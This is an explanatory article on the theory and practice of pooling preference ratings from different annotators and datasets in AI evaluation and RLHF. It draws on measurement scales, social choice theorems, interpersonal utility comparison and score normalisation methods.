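# Comparing and Pooling Preference Scores from Different Annotators and Datasets

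## What a score measures and how scales can differ

AI developers collect large numbers of judgements about their systems' outputs from people called annotators. Some annotators rate a single output with a number, such as 70 out of 100, while others pick the better of two outputs without giving a number. Developers then pool the judgements of many annotators, often from several datasets, to work out which output or system people prefer overall. Pooling usually means adding or averaging, which makes sense only if the numbers share a scale, but two annotators who both answer "70" may mean different things by it.

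The problem is much older than AI. Economists have long argued over whether one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss, and survey researchers have argued over whether two people who rate their happiness 7 out of 10 are equally happy. Most of the vocabulary used for AI preference scores comes from those two debates.

### From judgements to a reward model

Many of the judgements are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the process in stages. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each annotator prefers, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The engineers use these comparisons to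 train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The chance that an annotator prefers y to a rival answer y′ is then

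P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Two items with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An item that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score changes no predicted choice, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the added amount could vary from prompt to prompt without changing the predictions. An answer that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. Doubling every score, however, would push the predicted chances further from even, so the scores do have a unit, which comes from the noise in people's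 choices.

The standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that when people's values conflict, fitting a reward model becomes a way of aggregating their preferences and implicitly fixes the trade-offs among them. Small errors in the scores can also have large effects, because if the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak, a slight gap between the scores of two answers can shift a large share of the language model's output from one to the other.

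RLHF usually uses comparisons, but some projects collect ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), 1,500 people held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on it. Kirk and colleagues wanted to record how strongly people preferred one answer to another, and they noted that a researcher can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They also conceded that ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are, but one of their two measures of a population's welfare is still the average rating.

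### Ordinal and interval scales

Whether such an average means anything depends first on what kind of scale each person's numbers form. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the standard classification, which sorts scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. Mineral hardness is the classic example. Harder minerals get higher numbers, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. The only changes that preserve this are positive affine transformations, which multiply every number by the same positive number and add a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such transformation (multiply by 1.8, add 32). The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30 on either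 thermometer, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention.

Averaging ratings requires an interval scale, on which the steps between points are equal. Suppose one system receives the ratings 3 and 3 on a four-point scale, and another receives 1 and 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If only the order of the points matters, the top point could just as well be labeled 10, and the second system would then have the higher average, 5.5 to 3. Stevens held that averages of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, but he saw no use in banning them because they often lead to fruitful results in practice.

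*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) applies the complaint to AI training. It argues that on a Likert scale, a short row of ordered options, a 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than a 5 out of 5. That comparison is about ratios, which need a true zero, but averaging does not need one. The paper also argues that an improvement of 5 should be worth exactly five improvements of 1, and this requirement does matter for averaging. It proposes asking annotators how much they would pay for a better answer. Dollar amounts are evenly spaced, but a dollar may matter less to a rich annotator than to a poor one, so the same amount from two annotators may not represent the same value.

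Economists make the same distinction between ordinal and interval scales for utility, a number representing how much a person values an outcome. Ordinal utility ranks outcomes, and cardinal utility also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

### Offset, stretch and uneven spacing

Suppose an annotator's ratings follow a simple rule:

rating = offset + stretch × underlying judgement

An annotator's offset is how far their ratings are above or below other people's for the same underlying judgement, so it is high for lenient annotators and low for strict ones. The stretch is how many rating points the annotator uses for a given difference in judgement. Some people use ratings from 5 to 95, while others who see the same differences stay between 40 and 60.

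Survey data suggest that these two numbers capture much of the difference in how people use a scale. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked 3,358 online respondents questions that should have had the same answer for everybody, such as how dark a circle was, and had them answer on a slider from 0 to 100. Respondents differed substantially in both offset and stretch. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a linear transformation of everyone else's, as the rule above implies. The respondents were not judging AI outputs, where people also disagree about what is good, so the study doesn't show how much of the disagreement over an output comes from scale use. Benjamin and colleagues also note that a common correction in economics, removing each person's average level, eliminates the offset but not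 the stretch.

Scales can also have uneven spacing. For a given annotator, the step from 50 to 60 may be small and the step from 90 to 100 large, and shifting and stretching the scale can't correct this. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, treat this as separate from comparability between people, because it would arise even if everybody used the scale identically. They conclude from their own experiments that people depart from even spacing on wellbeing scales, but only mildly. They also reproduced the regressions of 73 published papers on wellbeing. For about 20% of the results, some departure of plausible size would reverse the sign. The share would rise to about 60% if the scale were purely ordinal, so that any relabelling that kept the order was allowed.

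The relative sizes of effects were far more sensitive than their signs to the spacing between scale points. The estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could vary tenfold under plausible assumptions about that spacing. If people use sliders for AI outputs in the same way, a finding that annotators prefer one system to another will usually hold when the spacing is mildly uneven, but a finding that one improvement is worth three of another may well not.

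### Levels of comparability

Each person's ratings can form a perfect interval scale without sharing a unit with anyone else's. Suppose Ana gives output X 90 and output Y 40, while Ben gives X 50 and Y 60. X has the higher average, 70 to 50.

If we multiply Ben's ratings by 6 and subtract 280, his 50 becomes 20 and his 60 becomes 80. He still prefers Y, and the relative sizes of the gaps between his ratings stay the same. For example, a third output that he rated 55, halfway between the other two, would become 50, which is still halfway. The new numbers represent Ben's preferences as well as the old ones did, but the averages now favour Y, 60 to 55.

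The subtraction lowered both averages equally, so the multiplication alone caused the reversal. Ana prefers X by 50 points and Ben prefers Y by 10, so Y wins if Ben's ratings are multiplied by more than five. The result depends on how much one of Ben's points is worth in Ana's points, and neither set of ratings contains that information. Perhaps Ben hardly cares which output he gets, and the original numbers are fair to him, or perhaps he cares as much as Ana does but keeps his ratings near the middle of the scale.

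Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into collective decisions, has exact terms for how far different people's numbers can be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines levels of comparability by which changes can be made to people's numbers without losing information. A comparison is meaningful at a given level only if it still holds after every change that level allows.

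| Level | Changes that lose no information | Comparisons that remain meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal only | Any relabelling that keeps each person's order, different for each person | Each person's own ordering |
| Cardinal but not comparable | A positive affine transformation for each person, with separate offsets and stretches | Each person's own ordering and relative gaps |
| Unit comparable | A separate offset for each person, the same stretch for all | The above, plus gains and losses across people |
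| Fully comparable | The same offset and the same stretch for all | The above, plus who is better off than whom |

At the two lower levels, theorems by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen show that no pooling method meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Unit comparability makes a sum possible. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, explain that in a society of two, the sum is higher for X than for Y if one person gains more from the move to X than the other loses, regardless of who was better off to begin with. The same holds for the average.

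A rule that ranks options by the rating of the worst-off person needs comparable levels instead. In the original ratings, the lowest figure is 50 for X (Ben's) and 40 for Y (Ana's), so X wins. Subtracting 20 points from both of Ben's ratings changes only his offset, but it lowers the lowest figure for X to 30 and leaves the lowest for Y at 40, so Y wins. X still leads by 20 points on average, 60 to 40. Levels can be comparable without a common unit. If everybody shared a single ordinal scale, it would be possible to tell who was worst off but not by how much.

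Full comparability also has limits, which Roberts (2006) illustrates in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Suppose a rule treats utilities of 10 and 10 for two people as equal to 8 and 14. Because the scale's zero and unit are still arbitrary, the rule must also treat 10 and 10 as equal to 6 and 18. Such a rule cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. That would require a meaningful zero, which an annotator's slider has only if "Terrible" marks the same point for everybody.

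*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025), a paper on engineering systems that serve many users, describes full comparability as "often unwittingly assumed". Averaging ratings requires less than full comparability, as long as every annotator rates every output.

### When annotators rate different outputs

When the same annotators rate every output, their offsets cancel in comparisons between outputs. For example, if Ben scores every output 20 points lower than Ana does, the differences between outputs stay the same. When annotators rate different outputs, the offsets may not cancel.

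Two systems can appear in the wrong order when different annotators score them. Suppose a strict annotator gives system A 60 and a lenient annotator gives system B 70, so B scores 10 points higher. The lenient annotator would have given A 80, and if the two annotators differ only by a constant offset, the strict one would have given B 50. Averaged over both annotators, A scores 70 and B scores 60.

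A less lopsided assignment can also distort the comparison. Suppose each annotator rates many outputs, with the same scores as before, and the lenient one rates three quarters of B's outputs and one quarter of A's. Both systems then average 65, which hides A's true lead of 10 points. The error in B's favor equals the average offset of the people who rated B minus the average offset of the people who rated A. Random assignment makes this error zero in expectation, but with only a handful of annotators, chance can still decide a close comparison.

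This risk arises in practice when evaluating machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) worked with professional translators who marked errors as major or minor, and a fixed formula converted the marks into scores. Although the translators never chose a number, their scores were distributed differently, even when two of them had rated the same items. After inspecting the data, the researchers attributed this mainly to differences in harshness, with some translators marking errors as major that others marked as minor.

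Riley and colleagues then simulated repeated studies by drawing on nearly 140,000 annotations, and checked how often clear differences between systems in one study kept the same direction in the next. Based on the results, they recommend giving all systems' outputs for the same input to the same annotator. If each annotator sees equally many outputs from every system, the annotator's general leniency cancels out. Using the same inputs for every system also removes narrower biases, such as strict views on style in one subject area. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) uses this design, assigning the same three annotators to every system's translation of a document. Comparisons have the same advantage because one person judges both outputs.

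*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers the other extreme, a peer-review case in which two reviewers each score one of two papers and may use the scale in any way. It cites an earlier verdict that a raw 7 out of 10 is "potentially useless" on its own. A second rating from the same reviewer would at least show which paper that reviewer preferred, but not by how much in anyone else's units. Careful assignment of items to raters cannot supply that either. Ana and Ben both rated everything, and the choice between X and Y still depended on how much each of them stretched the scale.

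## The case for using only each person's ordering

If we don't know how Ana's points compare with Ben's, we can drop the points and keep only the order in which each person ranks the outputs. Defenders of this approach argue that better ratings would not help, because no evidence could show how to convert one person's units into another's.

### The objection to comparing people

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known statement of the view in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Many English economists of his time argued that moving income from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, since people value an extra pound less the more they have. Robbins accepted that this holds for any one person, but denied that we can infer from it how a pound's value to a rich person compares with its value to a poor person.

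His argument depends on what observers could test. If they disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. They have no similar way to settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, neither can look into the other's mind, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction.

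Robbins concluded that comparing different people's satisfaction is "essentially normative" because whoever does it adopts a convention about how much each person counts. Western democracies assume, for purposes such as taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins thought that if someone from another society insisted that members of his caste felt ten times as much satisfaction, we could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. Narens and Luce (1983) trace many economists' arguments to principles like those of the earlier economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in two minds.

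In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa explain the difficulty of comparing people's utilities by analogy with measuring length. Two people whose measuring sticks use different units can find the ratio between the units by measuring the same object. Utility seems to have no such object, because two people may value any given thing differently. Shared reference items are an attempt to supply one.

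Kenneth Arrow made the same doubt part of modern social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Arrow also held that measuring one person's utility has no meaning relevant to welfare comparisons, so on his view even a perfect interval scale for each annotator would add nothing to their ordering.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

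Arrow then asked what a group can do with orderings alone. He looked for a method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking that meets five conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers all options and is consistent, so that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
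- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on where anyone places Z. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no method meets all five. Majority voting on each pair, for example, can break the second. If one annotator ranks three outputs X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The theorem does not apply to two options, so a head-to-head test of two systems can rely on a majority of preferences.

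Interval-scale ratings hold more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the extra information does not help when each person's scale has its own arbitrary offset and stretch. Under independence, a method can compare X and Y using only the two ratings each person gives them. The result must also stay the same when one person's ratings undergo a positive affine transformation, which can turn any two different ratings into any other two in the same order, so only the order of each person's two ratings can affect the result.

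Ben rates X at 50 and Y at 60. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 500 turns these ratings into 0 and 100, while dividing by 10 and adding 49 turns them into 54 and 55. A method that must treat all these pairs alike can use only the fact that Ben prefers Y, not the size of the gap. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, quotes Sen's comment that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", and Arrow's theorem does still apply to such a method.

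### One printed scale, many utility scales

Annotators usually see the same slider with the same labels, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that this does not give them a common scale. The slider limits which numbers they can give, but it does not determine how good an output must be to earn a particular number. On a slider from 0 to 100, one annotator may keep all their scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. These two differ only in offset, which cancels if both rate every output, but annotators can also differ in how widely they spread their scores.

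Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on Craig Boutilier's 2003 proof of conditions under which averaging utilities across people is legitimate. Everyone must agree on the best and worst outcomes and give them the same two utilities. Translation might come close to meeting these conditions, because researchers can show annotators a correct and an incorrect translation as the two ends of the scale. Story writing cannot, because good stories differ too much for any one to mark the top. Even in translation, researchers are partly assuming that each endpoint has the same utility for everyone, because two people can agree on the best translation and still differ in how much they care about getting it.

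Coarse scales can also cause errors, even when an annotator's steps are perfectly even. Suppose the annotator must round every judgement up to a whole number. System X produces two outputs worth 3.0 each, and system Y produces outputs worth 2.1 and 3.1. X is better on average, 3.0 to 2.6, but the recorded ratings are 3 and 3 for X and 3 and 4 for Y, so Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.0.

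Unlike the average, the median rating doesn't depend on the grades being evenly spaced, because it uses only their order. But the grades would still need to mean the same thing to everyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in discussing voting by grades.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also object to comparing single outputs. A system might win most of these comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails catastrophically, and annotators may differ over how much such failures matter. Their protocol, system-level probabilistic assessment, asks about whole systems instead. Each annotator reads several outputs from two systems, preferably for the same prompts, and estimates the chance from 0 to 100% that one system is the better writer. Researchers can ask the question in both directions and drop anyone whose two answers total more than 110%. They then average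 the estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%.

In their main experiment, 90 crowdworkers read stories written for five prompts by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Earlier research suggested that each of the three larger models should beat the next smaller one, and that human writers should beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The new protocol produced all five results. The average estimated chance that the larger model was better fell from 69% for the two smallest models to 57.5% for the two largest.

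The same annotators' ratings on a five-point scale produced only two of the five results, placing the smallest model clearly below both the human writers and the second-smallest model. The score differences between the larger models were not statistically significant, and human stories scored significantly lower than the largest model's.

This is weaker evidence about comparability than the score of five to two suggests. The average ratings also put the four models in the expected order, although two of the gaps were too uncertain to count. Every annotator rated every system, so differences in leniency cancelled out. The protocols also differed in other ways, since one asked for a coarse grade for each story and the other for a fine-grained judgement of a whole system.

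A smaller test compared images that DALL-E, an image generator, made from normal prompts with images it made from prompts whose words the researchers had scrambled. Annotators preferred the images from normal prompts whichever way round the question was asked. They were overconfident after seeing only one image of each kind, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing at least four.

The protocol averages numbers that express certainty, so it is not purely ordinal. If two annotators put the chance that X is better at 60% and a third puts it at 10%, the average is 43%, and Y comes out ahead although most annotators lean towards X. The average is meaningful only if annotators report their probabilities without bias, which the protocol assumes. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede, the protocol also cannot measure how much better one system is, because everyone may be certain about a trivial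 improvement.

### What rankings leave out

The main objection to using only orderings is that they omit the strength of preferences. Suppose five annotators choose between formats X and Y for an answer. Three find X slightly more pleasant and would each gain 1 unit of utility from it. The other two use screen readers that garble X's tables, and would each lose 10 units. X wins the vote three to two, although its total gain is 3 units and its total loss is 20.

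Majority voting between two options maximises total utility when everyone has the same amount at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when stakes differ, the rule that maximises total utility weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake.

A follower of Robbins can answer that the figures of 1 and 10 assume the very comparison in dispute. But counting all five votes equally also needs a defence, and by Robbins's standard it is just as normative. Robbins himself did not reject all weighing of one person's interests against another's. Mises Wire, an economics site, quotes him describing his attitude to political action as "provisional utilitarianism" and calling most political calculations that do not treat people as equals "morally revolting". His argument shows that weights need an ethical justification, but it does not follow that they should ignore how strongly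 people are affected.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that evidence alone cannot determine comparisons of different people's utility but denies that this makes them impossible. He draws an analogy with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that several incompatible translations of a language can fit all the observable behaviour of its speakers. People still translate, using long-standing conventions to choose a translation. List argues that comparisons of utility can similarly rest on a moral judgement about certain states of affairs, or on an assumed link between utility and something observable.

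Whether orderings suffice also depends on the purpose of pooling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow's restriction to orderings may be plausible for voting, where rankings are often all that organisers can get. Someone who wants to rank options by how well off they leave people may have good reason to use more than orderings. On this view, a developer could choose an answer format by a vote of annotators and accept the result as fair, but could not infer that the winning format does users the most good.

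### When errors cancel in large groups

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, grants that utilities are comparable in principle and asks how much harm it does not to know the exchange rates. In his model, the planner would have to multiply each person's utilities by an unknown positive number to put them on the common scale. The planner also observes the utilities with some error. Pivato proves that if the planner simply averages the observed numbers, as though every multiplier were 1, the chosen option is close to the best one with high probability once the number of people reaches

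N = 8(M²s² + e²) / (pd²)

Here M is an upper bound on the typical size of the utilities, s² is the largest variance of the multipliers, and e² is the largest variance of the errors. The planner accepts a probability p that the choice falls more than d short of the best possible average. In Pivato's example, utilities lie on an 18-point range, M is 5, s² is 1 and e² is 5. With 600,000 voters, there is a 99% probability that the choice falls at most 0.2 points short.

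The formula gives a group size that is certain to be enough, though smaller groups may do equally well. Its guarantee is weak for projects the size of PRISM. With 1,500 people and a 95% probability, the same figures allow a shortfall of about 1.8 points, a tenth of the range.

The errors cancel only if the multipliers are unrelated to what people prefer. Suppose 100 annotators rate X above Y by 10 points each, and another 100 rate Y above X by 8. If the multipliers vary at random around 1 in both groups, X is probably the better choice. But if the people who favour Y tend to use a narrow part of the slider, so that one of their points is worth 1.5 of the others', Y leads by 1,200 to 1,000. The raw scores would still favour X, and recruiting more annotators of both kinds would not correct the mistake.

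Pivato obtains a similar result from rankings alone. The Borda count gives an option no points for each last place, one point for each second-to-last place and so on up the ranking, then adds the points. Suppose there are three options and everyone's utilities come from the same symmetric distribution, whatever order they put the options in. In a large enough population, the Borda winner is then almost certain to be close to the best option. A reward model trained on many people's comparisons can end up with an ordering similar to the Borda count's.

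With more options, the right number of points for each place depends on the distribution of utilities. For seven options with normally distributed utilities, on a scale from −1 for last place to 1 for first, second place should earn 0.56 points, while the Borda count gives it 0.67. The Borda count spaces all places equally, but normally distributed utilities are further apart at the extremes than in the middle, so the gap between second place and first should be larger.

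The screen-reader example violates the assumption behind these results, because the people who prefer Y have more at stake than those who prefer X. Pivato's analysis of majority voting shows that, for two options, a majority picks the one with higher total utility if the median and the mean of people's utility differences have the same sign. In the example, the differences in favour of X are 1, 1, 1, −10 and −10, with a median of 1 and a mean of −3.4, so the majority picks X although Y has higher total utility.

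The signs always agree if the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero. They also agree, with very high probability, in large populations whose utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution, provided no two options have the same mean. But nobody can tell from rankings alone whether a population meets such conditions, because rankings don't include the size of the differences.

### Which comparisons remain

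The Borda count uses only rankings and meets every one of Arrow's conditions except independence. It therefore seems to refute the conclusion Arrow and Sen originally drew from the impossibility theorem, that satisfactory group decisions require comparisons of people's welfare. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's interval-scale utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, also meets every condition except independence.

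Baccelli agrees that these methods refute the narrow claim that a method must assume a common scale for people's utility levels or units. But he defends the broader claim that any method that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator compares people in some respect. The Borda count compares the places options hold in people's rankings. Relative utilitarianism compares people's utility gaps, each measured as a fraction of that person's full range of utilities. Shifting or stretching a person's scale doesn't change these fractions.

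The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond suggested that the broader claim may be trivial, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that choosing a dictator involves comparing only names, while other methods involve comparing facts about how people evaluate the options.

If every utility is positive and each person's scale has a true zero but its own unit, a group can rank options by multiplying together everyone's utilities for each option. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 6 multiplies every product by 6, so the ranking doesn't change. When utilities are positive, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, including independence, but it requires a true zero, which an interval scale lacks.

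Without such a zero, a method that avoids a common scale has to give up independence and use other options to gauge how strong a preference is. Suppose Ana ranks X above Y and Ben ranks Y above X, so their Borda count is tied. A researcher then adds four outputs, which Ana places between X and Y and Ben places below both. X now gets five points from Ana and four from Ben, while Y gets none from Ana and five from Ben. X wins by nine to five, although neither annotator has changed their mind about X and Y. The count gives Ana's preference five times the weight of Ben's because X and Y are five places apart in her ranking and one place apart in his. If the four added outputs are near-copies of one another, those five places are poor evidence of how strongly she prefers X to Y.

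## The case for giving every annotator equal spread

Normalisation is a compromise between rankings, which ignore how far apart an annotator's ratings are, and raw averages, which give the most weight to annotators whose ratings are most spread out. It rescales each annotator's ratings by a statistic of those ratings, giving everyone the same spread while keeping the relative sizes of the gaps between their ratings. Its defenders argue that this gives every annotator an equal say, even when nobody can tell whose preferences are stronger.

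### Four common formulas

In the formulas, m is the number of outputs an annotator has rated, u is any one of the ratings, μ is their mean and σ is their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The last column shows each formula's results for the ratings 40, 50 and 90.

| Method | Formula | 40, 50 and 90 become |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | u − μ | −20, −10, 30 |
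| Range (0 to 1) | (u − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 0, 0.2, 1 |
| z-score | (u − μ) / σ | −0.93, −0.46, 1.39 |
| Rank-based | number of outputs rated lower / (m − 1) | 0, 0.5, 1 |

Mean-centring removes an annotator's offset but not their stretch, so it does not equalise spread. The range and z-score formulas remove both, so an annotator who gave 4, 5 and 9 would get the same normalised scores as the one in the table. The rank-based formula also discards the spacing, so ratings of 40, 89 and 90 would again become 0, 0.5 and 1. If all annotators rank the same outputs, adding up the rank-based scores gives the same order as the Borda count.

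None of the formulas settles the disagreement between Ana, who gave X 90 and Y 40, and Ben, who gave X 50 and Y 60. After range normalisation, Ana's ratings are 1 and 0 and Ben's are 0 and 1, so X and Y tie. When there are only two outputs, each annotator's preferred output gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. Z-scores have the same effect because they turn any two different ratings into 1 and −1. Normalised ratings hold more information than votes only when annotators rate at least three outputs.

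### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend equal spread in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories against each other, but the same mathematics applies to weighing different people's preferences.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three things a person might mean by normalising. One could believe that everybody's best and worst outcomes really are equally good and bad for them. One could accept that some people have stronger preferences and still think it unfair to let a "utility monster", someone with enormously strong preferences, decide everything. Or one could agree with Robbins that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and use normalisation as a fair way to reach agreement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues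 agree that equal say matters for the second and third purposes, but disagree among themselves about whether it bears on how strong preferences actually are.

In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens published a set of axioms for relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. They replaced Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives with the weaker requirement that redundant options make no difference. An option is redundant if some gamble over the other options is worth exactly as much to every person. For example, if every annotator values an output as much as a coin flip between X and Y, adding that output must not change how the group ranks X and Y. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends the result to people who also disagree about probabilities, by averaging their beliefs and then adding their rescaled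 utilities.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive the same rule more simply. They start from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if a group's preferences over gambles are consistent, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

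To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag imagine a set of options in which each option is the best for one person and the worst for everyone else. Swapping people's names changes nothing of importance, so an impartial planner must be indifferent between the options. Moving one person from their worst option to their best must therefore count as much as doing the same for anybody else, which is what range normalisation achieves. A further axiom extends these weights to other sets of options. Under this axiom, removing an option does not change the ranking of the rest if each person values some remaining option, or gamble over remaining options, as much as the one removed. The proof needs at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, or 3,004 for a project with 1,500 annotators. This is easy to reach if every answer a system could give counts as an option.

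A pricing example from the same paper shows how much giving everyone equal say can differ from adding up money. A seller with no production costs can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Economists usually judge such choices by consumer surplus, which is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid. The surplus totals $71,250 with separate prices and $82,500 with the single price.

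Peitler and Schlag instead measure each group's surplus as a share of what it would be if the product were free. With separate prices, students and adults both get 25% of their maximum. With the single price, students get about 6% and adults about 33%. If the groups are equally large, separate prices score higher on this measure, because the students' loss under the single price is smaller in dollars than the adults' gain but larger as a share of their maximum. Someone who thinks the adults' extra dollars reflect a larger gain in wellbeing will see this as a mistake. A defender of equal say can reply that willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have.

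### Which measure of spread to equalise

People who agree on equal say can still disagree about what should be equal. Suppose two people rate four options:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Both people's ratings run from 0 to 100, so range normalisation divides each rating by 100. A totals 1.00, B 1.05 and C 1.00, so B wins.

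The standard deviations are about 42.6 for person 1 and 50 for person 2. Dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation turns person 1's rating of 100 into 2.35 and person 2's ratings of 100 into 2.00. A now totals 2.35 and B 2.12, so A wins. Full z-scores would also subtract each person's mean, but that lowers every option's total by the same amount.

The results differ because person 2 splits the options evenly between the two ends of the scale, which produces the largest standard deviation possible for a given range. Person 1 puts three of the four options at or near the bottom. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives each of person 1's points more weight than each of person 2's.

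Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this is an improvement, because people whose ratings cluster at the extremes have too much influence under range normalisation. In their example, Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth. She would have to even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

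An annotator who gives every output either 0 or 100 has a similar advantage. Whenever they score one output above another, the gap is 100 points, while an annotator who saves 0 and 100 for rare extremes usually leaves a much smaller gap.

The main argument for the standard deviation is geometric. Treat a person's ratings of m options as a point in a space with m dimensions. Someone who rates everything equally has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a person's influence by the distance from their point to the nearest point at which all the ratings are equal. For ordinary straight-line distance, that nearest point has every rating at the person's mean, and the distance is

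√[(u₁ − μ)² + … + (uₘ − μ)²] = √m × σ

Everyone has rated the same number of options, so giving people equal influence in this sense means giving their ratings equal standard deviations. In the example, person 1 is 85.3 points from indifference and person 2 is 100.

The argument supports different methods if we measure distance differently. If distance is the largest gap on any single option, both people are 50 points from indifference, and the argument supports range normalisation. If distance is the sum of the gaps, the distances are 105 and 200, and the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

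They also argue from voting power, considering what happens if one person is given slightly more weight before anyone knows what other people want. If the extra weight must be equally likely to change the decision whoever receives it, then everyone's scores should have the same average gap between pairs of options. If it must instead bring each person the same expected gain, everyone's scores should have the same standard deviation. They prefer the second condition because it takes account of how much people gain as well as how often they get their way. Only the standard deviation has support from both the geometric and voting arguments, and they tentatively conclude that it is the best choice.

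Amartya Sen had earlier doubted that any such choice could avoid being arbitrary. He argued that setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 seems fair, but so does setting the worst to 0 and making the utilities total 1. Researchers in computational social choice often use a version of the second rule. In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) writes that their standard assumption is that each person's utilities for all items add up to one.

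Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's alternative, which makes each person's scores total 1, because it treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one annotator loves one output out of ten and gives the others 0, while another loves nine and gives the remaining one 0. The first annotator's favourite gets 1, while each of the second annotator's nine favourites gets about 0.11. Range normalisation and z-scores both treat the two annotators alike.

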